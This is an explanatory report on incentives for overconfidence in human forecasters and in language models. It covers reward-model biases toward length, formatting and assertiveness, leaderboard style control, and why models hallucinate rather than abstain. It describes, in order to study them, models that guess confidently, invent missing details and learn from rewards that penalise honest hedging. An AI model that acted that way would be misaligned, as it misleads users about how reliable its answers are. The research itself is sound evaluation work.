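In the first model, clients learn the actual growth rate and judge her research by comparing that rate with the estimate they think her research produced. If they assume that she forecasts honestly, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that the estimate was 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would look better informed if they thought the estimate was 3%. She can make them think so by forecasting 2.5%.

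Her concern for her reputation therefore gives her a reason to move her forecasts towards the consensus. Clients who understand this will stop taking her forecasts at face value. In one equilibrium of the model, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour, she can credibly tell them whether her research points above or below the consensus, but not by how much, so wanting to look well informed makes her vague rather than overconfident.

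The second model is a contest in which the most accurate forecasters share a prize. A forecaster who wins with a forecast close to the consensus will probably share the prize with many others, so she has a reason to move away from it. Doing so makes her less likely to win, but she would share the prize with fewer people if she did. With the numbers above, she forecasts about 3.2% in this model, instead of the honest 3%.

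*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two models. Forecasters are too cautious if reputation matters more to them and exaggerate if winning matters more. They are exactly honest only if the two pressures happen to cancel. Public attention to the single best forecaster strengthens the pressure to win.

The contest model describes bold predictions, which are not quite the same as overstated certainty. A 2007 paper by Lichtendahl and Winkler makes a similar argument about stated probabilities. According to LeCompte's review of investment research, the paper argues that forecasters who compete on relative performance have good reason to state extreme probabilities. For example, if the two stock advisers competed for a prize on each stock, and it went to whoever's forecast was closer, the overconfident adviser would win seven prizes out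 of ten.

Real forecasts fit the contest model better than the reputation model. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and colleagues, who found that high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, as expected if forecasters exaggerated. But forecasters who sincerely overrated their own research would make the same errors. The studies also examine forecasts, not who gets hired or keeps clients, so they are only indirect evidence that the financial industry rewards exaggeration.

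In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation model in a laboratory by rewarding participants for seeming well informed. As the model predicts, participants were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, but some of their behaviour did not fit the model.

### When people see the errors

A confident expert can lose more credibility from a mistake than an unconfident one, as experiments on courtroom witnesses show. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged two witnesses, one confident and one not. In a version that The Psychologist describes, the witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and people at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident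 one more credible.

It is sensible to lose more trust in a confident witness than in an unsure one after a mistake, because the mistake shows that her confidence is a poor guide to when she is right, while the unsure witness had warned that she might be wrong. In later experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, people who had evidence of a witness's calibration relied on it more than on her confidence or accuracy alone.

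The stock advisers had also made mistakes, yet students preferred the overconfident one. Sah and colleagues suspected that the witnesses' errors were easier to interpret, and tested this by varying how easily people could learn whether an adviser was right.

In the first experiment, 184 people guessed weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser, who was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure. The adviser was either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs, and participants learned the true weight each time. After five more photographs without feedback, they rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5.

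| Adviser | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on the first five | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong on the first five | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped advisers who had been right and hurt those who had been wrong. How far participants moved their own estimates towards the adviser's depended mainly on whether the adviser had been right, and the adviser's confidence made no clear difference.

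The second experiment had 377 participants and five photographs. Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never did, and others could buy the information. The table shows how far participants moved, on average, from their own estimate towards the adviser's, where 100% means fully adopting the adviser's estimate.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
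|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. Without feedback, participants followed wrong advisers as readily as right ones. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern with chatbots. A chatbot's record affected how often students followed it only when the students learned the correct answers.

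Most participants who could buy information never did. That was often reasonable, because the information cost one lottery ticket when a photograph could earn at most two, and it arrived only after they had given their final answer for that photograph. But the price was the same for every adviser, and participants bought information 1.58 times on average when the adviser was unsure and 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. Overconfidence therefore helped advisers both by making them more persuasive and by leading participants to check less.

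The confident adviser was about twice as persuasive as the unsure one among participants who never bought information, but confidence made no difference among those who did. Checking may have protected them, or people who chose to check may already have been less impressed by confidence.

### How clear the record has to be

How easily people can learn about advisers' errors seems to explain much of the difference between these studies, but knowing about errors doesn't always stop people from rewarding overconfidence. In Radzevick and Moore's market, buyers knew which advisers had been wrong and still favoured the confident ones.

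The most likely reason is that their advisers' records were harder to read. Sah and colleagues' advisers were always right or always wrong, which was obvious after five photographs. Real advisers are right some of the time. If one is right 60% of the time and another 40%, the better one has the better record after four rounds only about 59% of the time. They are tied 23% of the time, and the worse adviser is ahead the rest of the time. A buyer who gives more weight to confidence than to such a short record isn't necessarily foolish. Buyers in the market could also compare four advisers' confidence at a glance, while Sah and colleagues' participants each saw only one adviser.

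Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied a tournament that kept forecasters' records over several years, and found that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. These forecasters were not Tetlock's experts, so scorekeeping may not fully explain the result. The result is still encouraging, because competitions can also lead people to exaggerate. Whether they do depends largely on the scoring rule. A prize for the single best guess rewards bold claims, whereas Tetlock's method of scoring probabilities over many questions heavily penalises anyone who is often wrong when they say 90%.

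Advisers may also overestimate how much certainty their customers want. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisers may knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit. But in the same researchers' earlier experiments, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), people liked confident advisers but did not mind uncertain advice. An adviser can be confident while giving uncertain advice, as when a doctor says firmly that a treatment has a 70% chance of working.

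Some customers even prefer moderate confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to think reflectively considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation left little room for doubt.

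## Which surface features win in preference data and reward models?

When people choose between two chatbot answers, they tend to prefer the one that is longer, more heavily formatted or more assertive, or that has more citations. Reward models learn from such choices. Developers have worked hardest on correcting the bias toward length, and some recent reward models now err toward favoring shorter answers. But all five reward models in a 2026 test still gave answers lower scores for admitting doubt.

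Votes alone can't show that a feature misleads people, because a long answer may win by explaining more. Reward models are easier to test. A researcher can score two versions of an answer that differ in only one feature, so any difference in score must come from that feature.

### Length

Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs a chat app that sometimes asks users to compare answers from two unnamed models. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The rest were mostly ties.

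Much of the apparent improvement from early RLHF came from longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal et al., 2023) reported that training on a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether newer reward models still have this bias. They had a small language model attempt school maths problems many times. For each problem, they chose one right solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words on average). The same model then padded the right solution to about 477 words without changing the answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one.

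| Reward model | Right solution, original length | Right solution, padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions were about equally long, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for length rather than skill at maths. For the four newer models, padding made the right solution less likely to win. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

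A reward model can reasonably give a 477-word answer to a school maths problem a lower score for its length, but not so low that a wrong solution scores higher. On RewardBench2, a varied set of test questions, all four newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of that correlation may exist because the longer answers were better.

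### Formatting and cheerfulness

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, estimated how much length, lists, headings and bold text each helped an answer win votes when the others were equal. Length mattered most by far, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of length on the group's scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one extra unit of lists would raise it to just under 51%.

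When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111 and the weight for bold text to 0.056. Formatted answers tend to be long, so much of the apparent preference for formatting in these votes may have been a preference for length.

A model can lose votes by not formatting its answers. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text in Scale AI's app, and its rank rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting.

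Tone also affects which answers users prefer. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to label the tone of each answer from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Like a confident tone, a cheerful one can win votes without making an answer more accurate.

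RM-Bench tests whether reward models score answers higher because of their formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a language model rewrites each answer so that there are three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The test then pairs every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one. A reward model that relies on formatting does well when the better answer is in the more elaborate style and badly when it is in the plainer one.

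*BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test built from Arena votes. It uses pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Such votes show that the preferences for length and formatting are only tendencies.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores varied slightly with how closely an answer's wording resembled that of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, which would explain only about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Training a model on these scores may therefore teach it to imitate another model's wording.

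### Sounding sure

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones, and found that annotators underestimated the rate of factual errors in the assertive ones. Annotators who are trying to reward accuracy can therefore produce preference data that favors an assertive tone.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models share this weakness. They took questions with known answers and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. They argued that a good reward model should rank plain right answers first, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers last.

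All five reward models generally scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, except the AllenAI model on one of the four sets of questions. Adding the hedge to the right answer also reduced how often it outscored an unhedged wrong answer, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time, scored the hedged right answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

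The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could recognise the right answer. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could recognise the right answer, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. The penalty would make some sense if it applied only to answers that the model could recognise as right.

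A hedge that specified the doubt might lower the score less than this stock phrase did, but experiments in which the answer ended with a label of low, medium or high confidence gave similar results. The confidence level that got the highest score was only weakly related to whether the reward model could pick out the right answer, with a correlation of 0.35 for the best of the five models and about zero for DeBERTa.

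### Citations

Citations can make an answer look reliable even to someone who never opens them. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) compared four search engines that answered questions in prose with citations. The engines whose answers people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Four engines are too few to establish a general pattern, and the result could arise without citations misleading anyone, because an engine that copies closely from web pages will cite them accurately but may not answer the question well.

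In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes in spring 2025 from a version of Chatbot Arena in which the models could search the web. Answers with more citations were more likely to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was supposed to support. Supporting citations helped an answer win (with a weight of 0.29), but irrelevant ones helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

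This doesn't prove that irrelevant citations won votes, since an answer with many citations of both kinds may have been better researched in other ways. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related subject or supported a slightly different claim, so even a voter who opened them could have missed the problem. Voters also weren't simply counting links, since answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, perhaps because its articles are long and often out of date on recent news. Even so, training a model on these votes would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

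A reward model would probably have even more trouble with citations than people do. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), it usually takes only the question and the answer as input. It can therefore learn that answers with citations win, but it can't open the cited pages to check the citations. Fein and colleagues did not test citations, so their results don't show how large this bias is in current reward models.

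### Removing a bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove some of these biases without retraining the reward models. A reward model converts a question and an answer into a long list of numbers, and computes its score from that list. The researchers collected the lists for many answers with a hedge and for the same answers without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the list h for any new answer:

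corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Here p has length 1, and p · h measures how far the list points in the hedging direction. If the list had only two numbers, 3 and 4, and only the first represented hedging, the corrected list would be 0 and 4. The reward model then computes its score as usual, but with much less information about whether the answer was hedged.

The correction nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging on a right answer, which fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and no reward model kept a penalty above 1.8 points. The reward models' scores for hedges also became more closely tied to whether they could identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version 65% of the time when it could identify the right answer, but only 34% of the time when it couldn't. Before the correction, its penalty for hedges had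 hidden this difference.

The same method partly fixed the bias against long solutions. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56% to 76%, and both Qwen models improved by 8 to 10 points. Skywork-Llama-8B's gain was too small to rule out chance. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 84% to 47%, as expected once it could no longer rely on length. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 barely changed.

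The practical benefit was smaller than these numbers suggest. When Fein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, the length correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method did not work for agreement with the user, because it also removed agreement with users who were right.

Removing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted points for every token in an answer. With the heaviest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

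Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy were about the same after training as before. A reward model with a strong bias against hedging therefore doesn't always make the trained model more confident, at least in a short training run. The penalty may have increased confidence because dropping hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

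Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, which would not reveal a problem like this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that such a test can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward can improve one language model and damage another, depending on what each tends to write. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select its answers, then checking accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they reviewed reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded. In their own retests, the method from *One Bias After Another* improved results with four of the five reward models and worsened them with the other.

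### How leaderboards correct for style

Leaderboards can adjust for style without changing any model. They use the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models, but with a score s for each language model instead of each answer. Style control adds terms for differences between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + wL × L + wF × F)))

L measures how much longer A's answer is, and F how much more formatting it has. The weights wL and wF measure how strongly voters favour each feature. The scores and weights are the values that best fit all the votes. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500.

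Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times, with these results:

| | Comparisons | Won by A | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 520 | 65% |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |

The plain Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of 0.36, which corresponds to winning 59% of the time, but only because A wrote the longer answer four times out of five. The longer answer wins 65% of the time no matter which model wrote it. Suppose we ignore formatting and add a length term L, which is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. The best fit then gives length a weight of 0.62 and A a lead of zero, which reproduces both the 65% and the 35% in the table.

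Adjusting for length also changed the rankings on Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. When LMSYS introduced style control in 2024, Grok-2-mini dropped from sixth to eighteenth and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

The same method can correct for other influences on votes. Scale AI adjusts for loading time, because its users tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps taking the wait as a sign of careful thought. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two corrections from May 2026, after the site began inserting comparisons into ordinary chats. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The changelog also records that in August 2025 Arena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model as the default for its search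 leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there.

None of these corrections accounts for factual accuracy. A model's corrected score estimates how often voters would choose its answers over a rival's if both were similar in length and formatting, so a false answer that convinces voters still counts as a win.

### When length is quality

Correcting for style can be unfair because longer or better-organised answers are sometimes better. In the worked example, voters may have preferred the longer answers because they explained more. Model A would then deserve the lead that the correction removes. The 1,000 votes fit this explanation and a preference for length itself equally well. LMSYS acknowledged this problem when it introduced style control, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

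There is some evidence that voters consider whether length is useful. In Miroyan and colleagues' data, the preference for longer answers was less than half as strong for factual lookups as it was overall. People who ask for a date probably don't want the three paragraphs that people often want from an analysis.

Some of the appeal of length is undeserved. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations made people trust answers more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers could separate length from accuracy because they controlled the length of the explanations and knew which answers were right. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting for the same reason.

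Style control can therefore show whether a model's lead depends on length or formatting, but not whether its answers are better. If the model stays ahead after the correction, those features can't be the main reason for its lead. If it falls behind, its longer answers may have been more helpful or just more impressive, and someone has to check them to find out which.

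## Why do language models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Language models guess partly because they learn to imitate text that states facts plainly, and they write this way even when they haven't learned the facts. Another reason is that most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made both arguments in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Some models released in 2026 decline to answer far more often than older ones, but others still guess at most of what they don't know.

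The paper opens with a test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

### Why training on text produces errors

Kalai and colleagues showed that a base model, which is a model trained to predict text, will usually make false statements even if everything in its training text is true. Their clearest case is facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules and apply them to new words, but it cannot work out a person's date of birth from their name.

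Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing, is that the next such statement would have the same 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday the text hasn't given. A base model imitates the text, so about a fifth of the birthdays it generates will be for people whose birthdays were not in the text. Nearly all of those will be wrong, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are false. The 200 birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may reproduce them correctly.

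Kalai and colleagues proved a bound of this form:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − δ − corrections

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. For birthdays, the corrections to the bound are about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples and 12 points with one million, so the bound is weak for small collections of text. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Ordinary pretraining keeps it close to zero, because if scaling the model's higher probabilities up or down by some factor would improve its fit to the text, further training would make that change.

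A model can avoid the errors that the bound implies by being miscalibrated. One that answered every question with "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would imitate its training text very badly. The proof therefore doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable, although Live in the Future, a commentary site, cited this research to call one model's high error rate "structurally inevitable". Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would not hallucinate if it combined a database of answers with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else.

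The theory also simplifies truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that could appear in the kind of documents the model learned from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever its output includes a claim that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates true statements from false ones, but assumes that the training text contains only true ones. Real training text contains many mistakes, which should make models err more.

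Many errors don't involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. Models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers could train a base model to admit what it doesn't know, but the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) they use to compare models discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. On ten questions with a 30% chance of success each, a model that guesses earns 3 points on average and one that abstains earns 0, and guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%.

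Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The ten guesses would gain 3 points for the right answers and lose 21 for the wrong ones, a total of −18. The model should decline all ten and answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

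| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Ten guesses at 30% | Ten abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −18 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −60 | 0 |

Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have taken points off for wrong answers. But Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular AI benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, and under the scoring guidelines "I don't know" may rank below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

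*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much information accuracy alone can leave out. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the post's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions if an error costs 1 point | If an error costs 3 points |
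|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

An accuracy leaderboard would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. That comparison is a little unfair, because neither model was told about a penalty, and they might have declined more questions if they had been.

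Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, later published a version of the argument in Nature.

### How models stopped avoiding questions

Models became less likely to avoid questions in the early 2020s. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers sorted the answers into right, wrong and avoidant.

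Larger models tuned to follow instructions gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. In pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models that differed only in tuning, the tuned versions generally avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Models also did not reliably avoid harder questions more often, as they should if they could detect which questions they were likely to get wrong.

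Much of the early models' avoidance, however, was text that failed to answer the question, not an admission that they didn't know. Users could at least see that this text was useless. When tuned models avoided a question, they more often explained that they didn't know the answer, but this happened too rarely to make up for the overall decline in avoidance.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether models' answers were right. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions that people recognised as difficult. They seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have caught more of the errors on science questions.

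The study left out models that reason at length before answering. In an informal follow-up, Zhou and colleagues collected examples of o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models attempting tasks beyond their ability, but hand-picked examples can't show how often this happened. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined questions more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined only 1% of questions, so reasoning ability alone doesn't make a model cautious.

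Zhou and colleagues also found that even the best models failed some easy questions, so users had no range of tasks they could safely stop checking. That problem has become much smaller. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test from November 2026 that repeats easy questions and gives credit only if the model is right every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing just over 92% of the groups of questions. Its error rate on a single answer must be much lower than the remaining 8%. If a test asked each question ten times, for example, a model that erred once in 100 answers would fail nearly 10% of the questions.

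### What preference training does to confidence

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if it has some internal measure of how likely it is to be right. Base models often have one. Two charts from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but that the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

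Training a model to predict text rewards accurate probabilities. If the model estimates that answer A is 60% likely and B 40%, it scores best by assigning them those probabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards the answer the model gives, so the model scores best by choosing A every time, and training can push the probability of A towards 100%. This would happen with an automatic marker as well as with human raters, so the GPT-4 charts don't show that human preference for confidence caused the loss of calibration. Reward models that give hedged answers lower scores would make it worse.

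Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training also reduces some errors that models pick up from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

A more recent experiment found little effect on calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 9.7 to 10.3 percentage points. That rise could easily be chance, so the paper's title overstates the result. The training was short, and the model often corrected the wrong answers before training began, which suggests that developers had already tuned it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the first round of preference training affects a base model.

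Sahoo also showed that developers can correct much of the miscalibration after training. Adjusting the model's probabilities using 200 extra questions cut the gap from 10.7 to 4.2 points on the remaining questions.

But users never see those numbers. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested whether 16 models' wording matched their internal confidence. They asked each model the same question 20 more times and counted how often the new answers supported the original claim. If a model stated a date without hedging but only 12 of the 20 new answers agreed, its wording would express 100% confidence, while its internal confidence would be estimated at 60%. That claim would score 1 minus the difference, or 0.6.

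The models did badly on this measure, and telling them to express uncertainty helped only a little. More elaborate instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own confidence raised scores by up to 61%. Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy sometimes made the wording less faithful. Even faithful wording can mislead, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times will state it confidently.

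### How newer models score when errors cost points

The best-known current test that penalises guessing is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software without searching the web. A right answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it by the same amount, and declining has no effect. Scores run from −100 to 100. This scoring is equivalent to a 50% confidence threshold in the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

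When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored slightly above zero. By spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. By then the company had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than these numbers suggest.

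The site also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article, defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers. That definition can't be right, because the article gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which add up to more than 100%.

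The table uses the published figures to estimate what each model did, treating the score as right answers minus wrong ones. The first three models took the original test, and the last two took the revised one.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 57% |
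| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, so it would rank first on accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer correctly but rarely guessed, so users could trust its answers much more. Google's models cut the share of questions they got wrong from 40% to about 5% with no loss of accuracy, which shows that developers can greatly reduce guessing.

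A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but was not among the three highest scorers.

The size of the penalty also affects which model scores higher. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 were right equally often when they gave an answer, but Gemini answered more questions. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Gemini scores about 14 and Claude about 10, but with a penalty of 3 points, Gemini scores about −67 and Claude about −56.

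Simple instructions can also reduce guessing. In September 2026, *Calling the AI bluff*, a test by the online AI services marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, asked 16 models to extract details from web pages that did not always contain them. The models invented 70.7% of the missing details without an instruction not to guess, and 20.2% when told to leave missing details blank and not to guess. The test was small, and the pages contained decoys, such as an old price in place of the current one. The models also had the text in front of them, and a detail missing from a page should be easier to recognise than a gap in memory.

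### Has grading changed, and would that be enough?

Grading has only partly changed. Artificial Analysis added its test to the general index it uses to rank models, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted. They argued that separate hallucination tests would achieve little while the main leaderboards kept rewarding guesses. The company's version of a legal benchmark now gives no credit to work that contains a serious fabrication. This discourages padding answers with made-up material, but a failed attempt still scores no lower than declining the task.

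OpenAI reported abstentions and errors as well as accuracy in its comparison, and says that errors are worse than abstentions. None of this shows how developers grade models during training, which probably matters more than how they report results.

There is also no direct proof that benchmarks cause the guessing. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises scores, but they did not train two models that differed only in how they were graded. Other causes are plausible. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026), Anthropic found a mechanism in one of its models that produced "I don't know" by default and switched off when the model recognised a name. Sometimes the model recognised a name but lacked the answer, and made one up. The immediate cause of these errors is that the model treats a familiar name as a sign that it has the answer, though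 better grading might lead training to correct this.

Penalties also work only if a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. A model that estimates an 80% chance but is right half the time will answer under a 75% threshold and lose a point per question on average. OpenAI argues that recognizing its limits can be easier for a model than answering correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

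The most practical objection is that users would leave an assistant that often said "I don't know". People in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were much less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. If users feel the same way about the products they choose, a company that made its assistant guess less could lose customers to one that didn't, regardless of what benchmarks rewarded.

The abstention rates above probably overstate this risk, because SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of hard questions that models must answer from memory. In ordinary use, a model would know more of the answers and could look up others. But search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the usual grading rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

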